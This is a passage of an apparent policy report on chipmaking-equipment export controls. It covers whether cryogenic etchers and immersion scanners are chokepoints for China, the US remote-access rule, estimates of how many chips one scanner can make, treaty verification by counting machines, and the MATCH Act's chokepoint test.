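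AMEC told investors in January 2026 that its process for etching extremely deep, narrow features in memory chips reached volume production in 2025, according to 世界新聞網's *刻蝕龍頭 中微去年淨利同比估增35%* (2026). AMEC did not describe the process as cryogenic. YMTC is an AMEC customer, and its third factory in Wuhan has sourced more than half its equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

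The XD-RIE is closer to a direct replacement. AMEC specifies aspect ratios of 70 to 90, according to TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026). At those ratios, a hole 100 nm wide would be 7 to 9 µm deep, enough for 400 layers in two decks. But neither TrendForce nor Electronics For You gives the machine's etch rate or operating temperature, or names a customer. A fab would also want to know how round and straight the holes are at the bottom, and how many wafers the machine can process before it needs cleaning.

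If AMEC's XD-RIE follows the schedule of the Primo Domingo, another of the company's new etchers, the first one would reach a customer in spring 2027. AMEC launched the Primo Domingo in March 2026 and shipped the first one in October, though IT之家 noted that the customer still had to verify AMEC's laboratory results. AMEC had more than 9,300 process chambers of all kinds on production lines by the end of September 2026, according to 快科技's *直指先进封装！中微首台等离子切割机交付* (2026). That total shows that chipmakers trust the company, but it is weak evidence of how well its cryogenic etching works.

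There is less evidence for NAURA, the other large Chinese etch company. A September 2026 article in 聯合新聞網, *北方華創稱3D DRAM兩步刻蝕突破性進展 助長鑫存儲繞過EUV制裁*, described a research paper in which NAURA engineers etched a 64-layer structure for 3D DRAM. Their process uses uncharged fluorine radicals to remove silicon-germanium layers sideways, more than 500 times as fast as it removes the silicon between them. 3D DRAM makers would need such a step, but the process doesn't replace a machine that drives ions straight down through oxide and nitride.

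### The reported trials at Samsung and SK Hynix

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC's etchers for their factories in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. Two of the sources said testing began about two years earlier. The companies had not decided whether to use the machines more widely. The sources said the companies wanted a backup supplier in case Washington stopped American firms from repairing or replacing the tools already in those factories.

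Samsung denied the report, telling Reuters that it had neither tested AMEC equipment for its China factory nor considered doing so. SK Hynix declined to comment. Samsung has reason to avoid offending Washington, but the report's sources were anonymous, so Samsung's role remains unclear. Korean interest is less surprising given a press release from some years ago, in which AMEC announced that a leading South Korean memory maker had put one of AMEC's etchers on a pilot line for 3D NAND.

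Even if the account is accurate, it concerns AMEC's etching equipment in general. Reuters did not report that the Korean companies were testing a cryogenic model, and it listed obstacles to any order, including a long qualification process, AMEC's smaller service network and pressure from Washington.

### Is it a chokepoint?

The case for calling these tools a chokepoint is that Lam and Tokyo Electron are the only established suppliers, and their machines etch deep holes in well under half the time. Even Tokyo Electron, with decades of experience in etching, took about three years to get from announcing its process to selling the machine. Only the American and Japanese governments would need to act to control exports, though Japan might hesitate. Tokyo Electron earned more than 40 per cent of its revenue from Chinese customers in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware.

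Cryogenic etch tools are less clearly a chokepoint because they have substitutes. A NAND maker can add a deck, bond wafers or buy additional conventional etch chambers, and YMTC has sold competitive memory while cut off from new American tools. No alternative to an immersion scanner is as cheap as adding a deck. A dry scanner can replace one at 7 nm but is close to its physical limit at 5 nm.

Chinese companies are also nearer to the frontier in etching than in lithography. AMEC launched a low-temperature machine seven years after Lam's first production tools, whereas SMIC's trial of a Chinese immersion scanner came 21 years after ASML shipped its first. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because a launch is an earlier stage than a trial in a fab. Still, according to the Russian article *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026), the scanners that SMEE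 presented in November 2026 were dry models using light of 248 nm or longer, so they do not narrow the gap in immersion.

| | Immersion scanners | Cryogenic etchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Advanced logic and DRAM | 3D NAND |
| Sellers outside China | ASML and Nikon | Lam and Tokyo Electron |
| Concentration index | About 9,740 in 2024 | 10,000 in about 2023; 7,450 if Tokyo Electron takes 15 per cent |
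| Best detour | Dry scanners with quadruple patterning | More decks with shallower holes |
| Cost of the detour | Less economical at 7 nm, barely feasible at 5 nm | One extra deck at 400 layers |
| Closest Chinese machine | 28 nm-class scanners in trials | AMEC's XD-RIE, launched in September 2026 |
| Effect of a shortage on AI | Fewer processors and less HBM | Fewer or costlier storage drives |

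Few companies sell cryogenic etchers, but the tools only partly meet the other tests for a chokepoint, which are necessity, poor substitutes and slow entry by new sellers. They are a chokepoint for the tallest and cheapest NAND, but not for NAND in general or for AI accelerators.

That could change as memory chips gain layers. NAND makers add about 30 per cent more layers with each generation, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so a company starting from 400 would pass 1,000 in four generations. A chipmaker limited to conventional etching would then need two or three extra decks instead of one. AMEC would also have those four generations to get its low-temperature machine working in YMTC's factories.

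## Why AI policy tries to control machines as well as chips

The United States already restricts sales of AI accelerators to China. Those restrictions would achieve little if China could make enough good accelerators itself, so some policymakers also want to keep China from getting the machines used to make them. They draw on compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI most easily through the computing power it needs. Several proposals for international AI treaties use the same idea, and some would have inspectors count the machines in each fab.

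### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Developing AI takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for concentrating on compute. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

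Very few companies besides TSMC and ASML can produce advanced chips or the machines used to make them. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments need the leverage this gives them before a model exists, because a finished model runs on fairly little hardware and thieves can copy it.

The case for controlling machines is older. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, then at CSET, argued that democracies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Khan now directs the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Brown, a former export-control official, called for a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2025) had already warned that these scanners could give China enough chips to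 speed up its AI progress.

### Four places to apply a control

Governments can restrict finished chips, remote access to chips in foreign data centres, the machines that make chips, or the parts inside those machines.

| | Finished chips | Remote access | Machines | Machine parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number to watch | Over 20 million AI chips | Every large customer of every AI data centre | About 130 new immersion scanners a year | Many parts, but few makers of the critical ones |
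| Ease of evasion | Easy to smuggle | A front company can rent the chips | Hard to smuggle, easier to divert after a legal sale | Easier to smuggle than a whole machine |
| Delay before effect | Months, or longer if the buyer has a stockpile | Months | Years | Until spares run out |
| Durability | Until the buyer can make its own chips | Until the buyer can make its own chips | Until the buyer can make its own machines | Until the buyer can make its own parts |
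| Harm to ordinary users | Small | Small | Large | Large |

*How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. By contrast, ASML ships only about 130 immersion scanners a year and often services them on site, so it should know where most of them are.

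Chinese fabs rarely need to smuggle a scanner because they can buy some models legally. The Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips. In testimony to Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) claimed that these firms then stockpile the machines or divert them to advanced production lines. The CTS report adds that a company can send half-finished wafers from one fab to another, so the scanner never has to move. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China could buy scanner parts through other countries, but they think assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying a complete one.

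A ban on chips takes effect sooner than a ban on machines, but stockpiles can delay it. Before US sanctions stopped the trade, TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, according to government sources cited in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. A ban on new scanners leaves the old ones running, so it takes years to have much effect, but that effect may last longer. The AI Futures Project forecasts domestic 7 nm production in the mid-2030s, which would keep the ban effective for nearly a decade.

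Controls on chips and machines work best together because restricting chips limits China's supply now, while restricting machines makes it harder for China to replace the missing chips later.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in a third country. US officials had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because nobody shipped anything to the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, reversed that position for large amounts of computing power.

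A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, wherever in the world the data centre is. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company is restricted if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China.

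The rule covers several possible workarounds. Data centres that share workloads count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and operators need a licence if they later offer this remote access on chips they have already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and supplying it to a restricted company. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, now need licences for the chips themselves, with an exception for US-based companies.

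Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that BIS's remote-access rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies unless they include generative models. No rule on scanners could make that distinction, because a buyer can use a scanner to make any kind of chip.

Officials have to track who uses the chips for as long as the chips run. Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers, and a front company has a strong reason to lie. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had pushed for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act without one.

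The threshold still leaves room for substantial AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 750 H100s would take about 16 days.

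### How many AI chips one scanner can make

A rough formula shows how tightly the supply of scanners limits the supply of AI chips:

good dies per year = (exposures per year ÷ immersion exposures per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

Fedasiuk and Torres give a maximum of 2.4 million exposures a year for the ASML model that China buys most, counting one pass over a whole wafer as one exposure. A scanner would reach that by processing 275 wafers an hour without a break. Scanners stop for maintenance and sit idle when no wafers are ready, so the middle case below assumes three-quarters of the maximum and the low case assumes half.

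The number of immersion exposures per wafer is the least certain input. *The Fab visualizations* gives 30 to 34 for a 7 nm process without EUV, but attributes the figure only to "industry estimates". Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps of all kinds. The low case assumes 80 immersion exposures, which is deliberately pessimistic because cheaper dry scanners can handle many of the steps.

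A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 square centimetres or 80 dies of 6.7 square centimetres. At SMIC's estimated 7 nm defect density of 0.14 per square centimetre, the yield would be 33 per cent for the larger dies and 39 per cent for the smaller ones. The low case uses a yield of 20 per cent, the bottom of Fedasiuk and Torres' range for SMIC's 5 nm process.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
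| Exposures per year | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 80 | 34 | 30 |
| Finished wafers per year | 15,000 | 53,000 | 80,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| Yield | 20% | 33% | 39% |
| Good dies per year | 195,000 | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Ascend 910C accelerators per year | 73,000 | 430,000 | 940,000 |

The last row accounts for packaging losses. Each Ascend 910C joins two dies, and about 75 per cent survive packaging, according to industry sources cited by Wccftech. The CTS report estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of these accelerators a year, which is near the low end of the range.

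The middle case, about five million dies, fits another published estimate. Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that 20,000 wafers a month could yield several million AI chips a year. SemiAnalysis, the source of the wafer figure, writes "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers hold at most 1.6 million dies of this size even if every die works, so the yearly figure must be the right one.

Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million dies. Two scanners could print them all in the middle case, and nine could even in the low case. Chinese fabs have imported more than 300 scanners. They need most of them for other products, such as phone processors, DRAM and older kinds of chips, and the HBM in each accelerator takes up scanner time too. But a government that prioritized AI could reassign a few machines. In the middle case, Huawei's dies would use about a tenth of the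 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Tom's Hardware expected SMIC to be able to make by 2026.

The number of scanners therefore only loosely limits AI chip production. Cutting China's purchases by half would probably hurt makers of phones and cars before it hurt Huawei. To restrict AI chips this way, the supplier countries would need to stop nearly all sales and also let the existing machines wear out. Advocates of the MATCH Act want both. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) predicts that ending both sales of the best machines and servicing of the old ones could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years".

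The formula assumes that a fab has enough of everything else. Yield, HBM or packaging may limit output first, and not every immersion scanner is accurate enough for the finest layers. Suitable scanners could therefore run short sooner than the total suggests, though probably not at anything like 300 machines.

### Counting machines to verify a treaty

Export controls are meant to keep one country behind, whereas a treaty would restrain all its members, and each would want proof that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Small data centres are hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

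*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals. Six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs and two would control exports of fab equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is stricter about machines than about chips because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for much longer. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an executive council led by the United States and China. Without that rule, a country could join, build up its fabs and then leave. The council could also cap annual chip production, and production would stop at any fab that inspectors could not monitor.

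*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches how an inventory of machines might work, though it does not recommend it as policy. Toolmakers would report the advanced machines they produce, and fabs would report the ones they have. Inspectors could compare the two lists and visit fabs to look for undeclared machines. Monitors at the gates could watch for machines and chips going in or out, and instruments on the production line could record what the fab was doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that if a treaty required a fab to close, satellite images and electricity readings could help confirm that it had closed.

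*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its number of lithography machines. That estimate would be loose, since the high figure for a single scanner is 13 times the low one. Records of how many wafers each scanner exposed, and for which products, would narrow it considerably. Inspectors would also have to count immersion scanners, because SMIC makes AI chips without the EUV machines that the institute's draft lists as an input to monitor. Counting cryogenic etchers would add little, because they limit the supply of storage, not accelerators.

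An inventory of chipmaking machines doesn't show where existing chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, enforcement would fail first at finding those chips. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A secret fab for advanced AI chips, however, is still infeasible because of its size and complexity.

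### Objections to controlling machines

A control on machines may come too late. The institute's draft cites experts whose median estimates for when AI will automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033. If a ban began in 2027 and took three years to reduce China's output, it would take effect in 2030, after the earliest of those dates. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed number of scanners supports more capable AI each year.

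The control's breadth is harder to fix. Sastry and colleagues propose that compute governance exclude non-AI computing, to protect privacy and limit economic damage. A countrywide ban on immersion scanners goes against that advice because it also covers machines that make chips for cars and appliances. Supporters can reply that narrower rules have failed because fabs divert machines they bought for older chips. That is a good argument for a broad ban if the aim is to stop diversion, but it doesn't reduce the harm to people who have nothing to do with AI.

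China can also retaliate. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and in April 2026 it brought its export controls and anti-sanctions powers into a single framework. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, sweeping US legislation is likely to speed up Beijing's use of these powers.

Export controls also give China more reason to build its own scanners. If it succeeds, the supplier countries will lose their leverage. The draft treaty depends on the present concentration of suppliers, so a second supply chain for inspectors to monitor could make a later agreement harder to verify.

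## How existing export rules define the two machine classes

Export rules describe machines by properties that anyone can check against a data sheet. The US list gives each entry an export control classification number (ECCN), such as 3B001, where 3 stands for electronics, B for equipment that makes or tests products, and 001 for the individual entry. Most advanced chipmaking machines come under 3B001 or a newer entry, 3B993. Exporters need a licence to ship the most sensitive 3B001 machines to any buyer in China, but they need one for 3B993 machines only when shipping to certain factories and companies.

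### Turning a scanner into numbers

The current thresholds are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024 and sorts scanners by wavelength, resolution and overlay.

A scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm goes straight into 3B001. That covers EUV. At 193 nm or longer, a range that also includes older machines using 248 nm light, the other two tests decide. The resolution test covers any scanner with a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nm or less, where:

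minimum resolvable feature = K × wavelength / NA

This is the half-pitch formula with k1, here called K, fixed at its theoretical minimum of 0.25, so the exporter and the regulator get the same answer from the wavelength and the lens's numerical aperture (NA) alone. The result is 36 nm for an immersion scanner, 52 nm for the best dry 193 nm scanner, and 67 nm for a dry 248 nm scanner with an NA of 0.93.

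The 45 nm limit separates immersion scanners from dry ones. At a wavelength of 193 nm, it corresponds to a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.07, and no lens working in air can have an NA above 1. Even a perfect dry scanner would therefore have a calculated resolution of 48 nm.

The result depends on K. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls, long used a K of 0.35 in its own entry for scanners. With that value, the result for an immersion scanner is 50 nm, and the control does not apply.

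The distinction between immersion and dry scanners does not exactly match the distinction between machines that can and cannot make advanced chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that a dry scanner could print the lines of a 7 nm chip using quadruple patterning, but the resolution test does not cover such machines.

The overlay test then sorts immersion scanners into three entries. It uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. This overlay is smaller than the overlay between two different machines because a scanner repeats most of its own distortions. Scanners with a value of 1.50 nm or less fall into 3B001, and those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall into 3B993. Less accurate scanners fall into 3B991, a general entry for chipmaking equipment that carries much lighter controls.

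| Scanner | Minimum resolvable feature | Dedicated chuck overlay | US entry | US licence rule for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not tested | Not tested | 3B001 | Any buyer |
| ASML NXT:2000i and later | 36 nm | 1.50 nm or less | 3B001 | Any buyer |
| ASML NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 36 nm | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 3B993 | Certain factories and companies |
| Less accurate immersion scanners | 36 nm | Above 2.40 nm | 3B991 | Certain factories and companies |
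| Dry 193 nm scanners | 48 nm or more | Any | 3B991 | Certain factories and companies |

The NXT:1980i and NXT:2000i have the same resolution and similar overlay, which ASML specifies as 1.6 nm and 1.4 nm respectively. If two exposures each miss by that much in random directions, the error between them is about 2.3 nm on the older machine and 2.0 nm on the newer one. The 0.3 nm difference is small compared with the 8 nm margin for cutting lines at a 32 nm pitch. The 1.50 nm overlay limit is therefore a convenient place to divide ASML's catalogue, but it does not mark a physical barrier to making 7 nm chips.

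### How the US list reached its present form

In October 2022 the United States created a new export control entry, 3B090, for specialized deposition tools it considered essential to making advanced chips, such as machines that fill tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. The same rule restricted supplies to Chinese factories that made advanced chips and limited the help that American citizens and companies could give them.

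The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2023) answers 43 sets of comments. Many companies objected that the United States had acted alone. Several commenters warned that foreign toolmakers would "design out" American parts to escape US jurisdiction, which would hurt American suppliers without depriving China of anything. The bureau replied that it had taken a "scalpel approach" and could not wait for a formal international agreement.

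The 2023 rule abolished 3B090, moved its contents into 3B001 and the inspection entry 3B002, and added more kinds of machine. It also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo, and began to control the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which then fell under a subsection of 3B001.

The December 2024 rule moved these scanners to the new entry 3B993, along with six other kinds of equipment, including etchers for deep, narrow features. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that all seven kinds help to make advanced chips but are also used for ordinary ones, so they did not warrant a licence requirement for the whole country or a presumption of denial. Machines designed specifically for advanced chips, or used only for them, stayed in 3B001.

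The distinction depends on what the rules count as advanced. For logic, it means a process of 16/14 nm or below, or any chip with non-planar transistors, which stick up from the surface of the silicon. For NAND, it means 128 layers or more. For DRAM, the 2024 rule replaced a half-pitch test with measures of cell size and memory density. Manufacturers could already pack in more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, and the old test did not cover HBM.

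Moving the scanners made sense because a factory making 28 nm chips for cars also needs immersion, but it is less convincing as a judgement about what the scanners can do. The same rule describes multiple patterning as a process that lets older scanners make advanced chips, and it adds controls on equipment that would improve their ability to do so. One control covers tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm and either sit beside the machine that develops the resist or switch wavelengths very quickly. Another covers any product that raises a controlled scanner's output by more than 1 per cent, a threshold of fewer than three extra wafers an hour for a machine that exposes 275.

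### Which entry covers cryogenic etchers

US export rules define etchers by the shape of the holes they cut and by some of their parts, so a cryogenic etcher could fall under any of several descriptions. No US entry mentions cryogenic etching or sets a temperature limit for an etcher.

| Entry | What the etcher must do or have | US licence rule for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3B993.c.1 | Cut insulating films to an aspect ratio above 30, with an opening under 100 nm; pulsed radio-frequency power; gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds | Certain factories and companies |
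| 3B993.c.2 | Cut insulating films to an aspect ratio above 30, with an opening under 40 nm | Certain factories and companies |
| 3B993.c.3 | Pulsed power; gas valves under 500 milliseconds; a chuck with at least 10 separately controlled temperature elements | Certain factories and companies |
| 3B001.c.1.c | Pulsed power; gas valves under 300 milliseconds; a chuck with at least 20 such elements | Any buyer |

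The first description most closely fits the etching of memory holes in 3D NAND. Those holes are around 100 nm wide, and some are slightly too wide to count, but the test is what a machine can make, so an etcher that can also cut 95 nm holes to the required depth meets it. The second description is aimed at DRAM capacitors.

The last two depend partly on how many separately controlled temperature elements the chuck has. A cryogenic etcher with 20 of them, pulsed power and fast valves would need a licence for any buyer in China, while a colder machine with 19 might not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (September 2024) requires a licence to export the 20-element type to any country, with an exception for partners that have equivalent controls and a presumption of denial for China.

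The difference between 3B993 and a countrywide control may matter less than it seems for cryogenic etchers. American companies already need a licence to supply a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and NAND with 128 layers counts as advanced. Factories that make NAND with fewer layers have little use for a machine built for much deeper holes. A countrywide control would mainly stop a factory from buying the etcher for permitted work and then using it to make memory with more layers. The difference is much larger for scanners, because many factories that make older chips need them.

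US rules are stricter about the etchers that cut through-silicon vias (TSVs) for HBM. The December 2024 rule added them to 3B001 if they etch silicon faster than 7 µm per minute, reach an aspect ratio of at least 10, and keep variation in etch depth across the wafer to no more than 2 per cent. The stricter treatment suits a policy aimed at AI, since an accelerator contains HBM but no NAND. The etchers named in the first MATCH Act therefore had no legal category of their own when lawmakers proposed to ban them.

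### How US law reaches machines made abroad

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron builds etchers in Japan. The United States claims authority over such machines in two ways.

The older way of applying US export law to foreign-made products depends on their American content. A product bound for China normally comes under that law if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 per cent of its value. A smaller share is *de minimis*, or too small to matter. For certain chipmaking machines, the US government has cut the threshold to zero, so a single controlled American component can bring the machine under US law.

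The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made directly from certain American technology or software, or made in a factory whose main equipment comes directly from such technology or software. In December 2024 the United States extended this reasoning to parts inside a machine, so the rule now covers a scanner if it contains a chip made with American tools. Practically every modern scanner or etcher contains a chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to presume that any chip qualifies, because American tools are so common in chip factories.

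Two versions of the rule apply to chipmaking equipment. One covers the most sensitive machines in 3B001 when they are being shipped to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much longer list, including 3B993, but only when the deal involves a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign organizations.

The United States then exempted most of its allies. Machines exported from any of 33 named countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, generally don't need a licence unless the seller's headquarters or parent is in an embargoed country. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33. The bureau said it exempted the listed countries because their governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal power to control the machines themselves.

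| Sale to a Footnote 5 company in China | US licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ASML ships an NXT:2000i from the Netherlands | No | The Netherlands is exempt |
| Tokyo Electron ships a 3B993 etcher from Japan | No | Japan is exempt |
| A Japanese company ships a 3B993 etcher from Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is not exempt |
| An American company ships a 3B993 etcher from Malaysia | Yes | Neither the country nor the company is exempt |
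| A South Korean company ships a 3B993 etcher from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | South Korea is not on the list of 33 |

If the Chinese buyer is not a Footnote 5 company, the broader version of the rule does not apply. An American toolmaker's overseas plant could then sell that buyer a 3B993 etcher without a licence, provided the machine contained little enough American content and no other rule applied.

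A separate rule bars American citizens and companies from helping to deliver the most sensitive 3B001 machines to China, even when the machines are outside US jurisdiction. The bureau relaxed the rule after its first version in 2022 so that Americans could keep working for toolmakers based in closely allied countries.

### The Dutch and Japanese lists

The Dutch government has refused to let ASML ship EUV scanners to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which covered the NXT:2000i and its successors. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML's executives told investors the following January that they did not expect licences for "the NXT:2000 and up" in 2024. They estimated the loss at 10 to 15 per cent of the company's China equipment sales. The government had also partly withdrawn an existing licence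 for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

The Dutch control list did not at first include the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. From November 2023 the United States controlled them by applying a zero threshold for American content, but only for sales to Chinese factories making advanced logic chips. The US rule exempted scanners from any country that had put such machines on its own control list. The Netherlands added both models to its list in September 2024, so the decision on individual sales passed from the US government to the Dutch government.

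Japan acted earlier and more broadly, adding 23 categories of chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023: three for cleaning, 11 for deposition, one for heat treatment, four for lithography, three for etching and one for inspection. These include immersion scanners, so Nikon's machines already fell under the exception in the US rule. Japan named no target country. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but the procedures are simpler for 42 countries and regions, which do not include China.

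The three countries use similar technical descriptions but can reach different decisions about the same buyer. US officials normally refuse licences for Chinese factories making advanced chips. The Dutch government prefers to judge each case separately, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A Chinese chipmaker can therefore get a Dutch licence for an NXT:1980i by showing that it will make older chips, and the Dutch government has to rely on that promise after delivery.

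The American rules also depend more on who the buyer is. One company commenting on the 2022 controls pointed out that no ally had placed comparable restrictions on its own citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories. A list of controlled machines works well for products that only advanced factories need, such as EUV scanners, but less well for machines such as the NXT:1980i, because the same model can make both permitted and restricted chips.

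The gap is potentially wider for cryogenic etchers. Lam needs an American licence to ship one from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory. Tokyo Electron can ship a competing 3B993 machine from Japan without that licence, so only Japanese law could stop the sale. This hardly mattered while Lam had the market to itself, but it matters more now that Tokyo Electron is bringing out a rival machine.

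The Dutch government defends these differences as a matter of sovereignty. A foreign ministry spokesperson said each country is responsible for its own security policy and export controls, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*.

### Decisions about individual factories

Controls based on the buyer work only if a toolmaker can tell what a factory makes. The December 2024 rule lists warning signs that a seller must investigate. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that should not need it. Another is a bridge or tunnel joining an ordinary factory to an advanced one, because wafers could move between them. Both buildings then count as advanced unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This second sign does not help much if a company moves half-finished wafers between separate sites by lorry.

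It can be hard to judge whether a fab counts as advanced, as the case of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, shows. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers to stop certain shipments to two of its sites, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). The toolmakers reportedly included Lam, Applied Materials and the American inspection-tool maker KLA. One site, Fab 6 in Shanghai, officially makes 28 and 22 nm chips, which would count as advanced only if their transistors were non-planar. But sources told Reuters that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali had been developing a 7 nm process there since 2025 with help from SiCarrier, the toolmaker linked to Huawei. The other site, 8a, was believed to be still under construction.

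The department used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular customer or product. NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, reports that these letters take effect without the long process of writing a regulation. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA received similar letters about advanced Chinese factories in 2022, and the government later turned those restrictions into general rules. It has not always done so with more recent letters.

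A letter removes the seller's uncertainty about a factory, but binds only the companies that receive it. The Straits Times reported in *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments* that Hua Hong might be able to buy replacements from other foreign or Chinese suppliers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, welcomed the move but said it had to cover shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries "to have any effect".

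Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC used to have validated end-user status for their factories in China, which let them receive specified American equipment without a licence for each shipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew that status, effective 31 December. It said it intended to grant licences for what the factories needed to keep operating, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

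The three companies then received annual licences for 2026, covering Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory factories and TSMC's plant in Nanjing. With these licences, they didn't have to apply separately for every shipment, but shipments in 2027 need a new approval. A memory maker can spend several years moving a factory to a taller generation of NAND, so it now has to order etchers without knowing whether the US government will let it receive them the following year.

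## How the MATCH Act turns "chokepoint" into a legal test

The US Commerce Department now decides which chipmaking machines need a countrywide control, and it can move a scanner from one list entry to another without asking Congress. The MATCH Act would write a minimum list into law and give officials a test for adding to it. The bill has four versions: a House bill of 2 April 2026, a Senate bill of 13 April, a replacement House text of 22 April and a June amendment to the defence bill. All four cover immersion scanners, but only the first two name cryogenic etchers.

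### What the April bills count as a chokepoint

The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), requires officials to identify "chokepoints" that meet two conditions. First, US export law must be able to cover the machine or component. This condition excludes very little, because an item meets it by containing a trace of controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. Second, officials must determine that no "country of concern" makes the machine in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba are countries of concern.

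A class of tool stops being a chokepoint only when a Chinese machine in that class matches the leader in quality and is produced in high volume, so twenty excellent scanners a year would not be enough.

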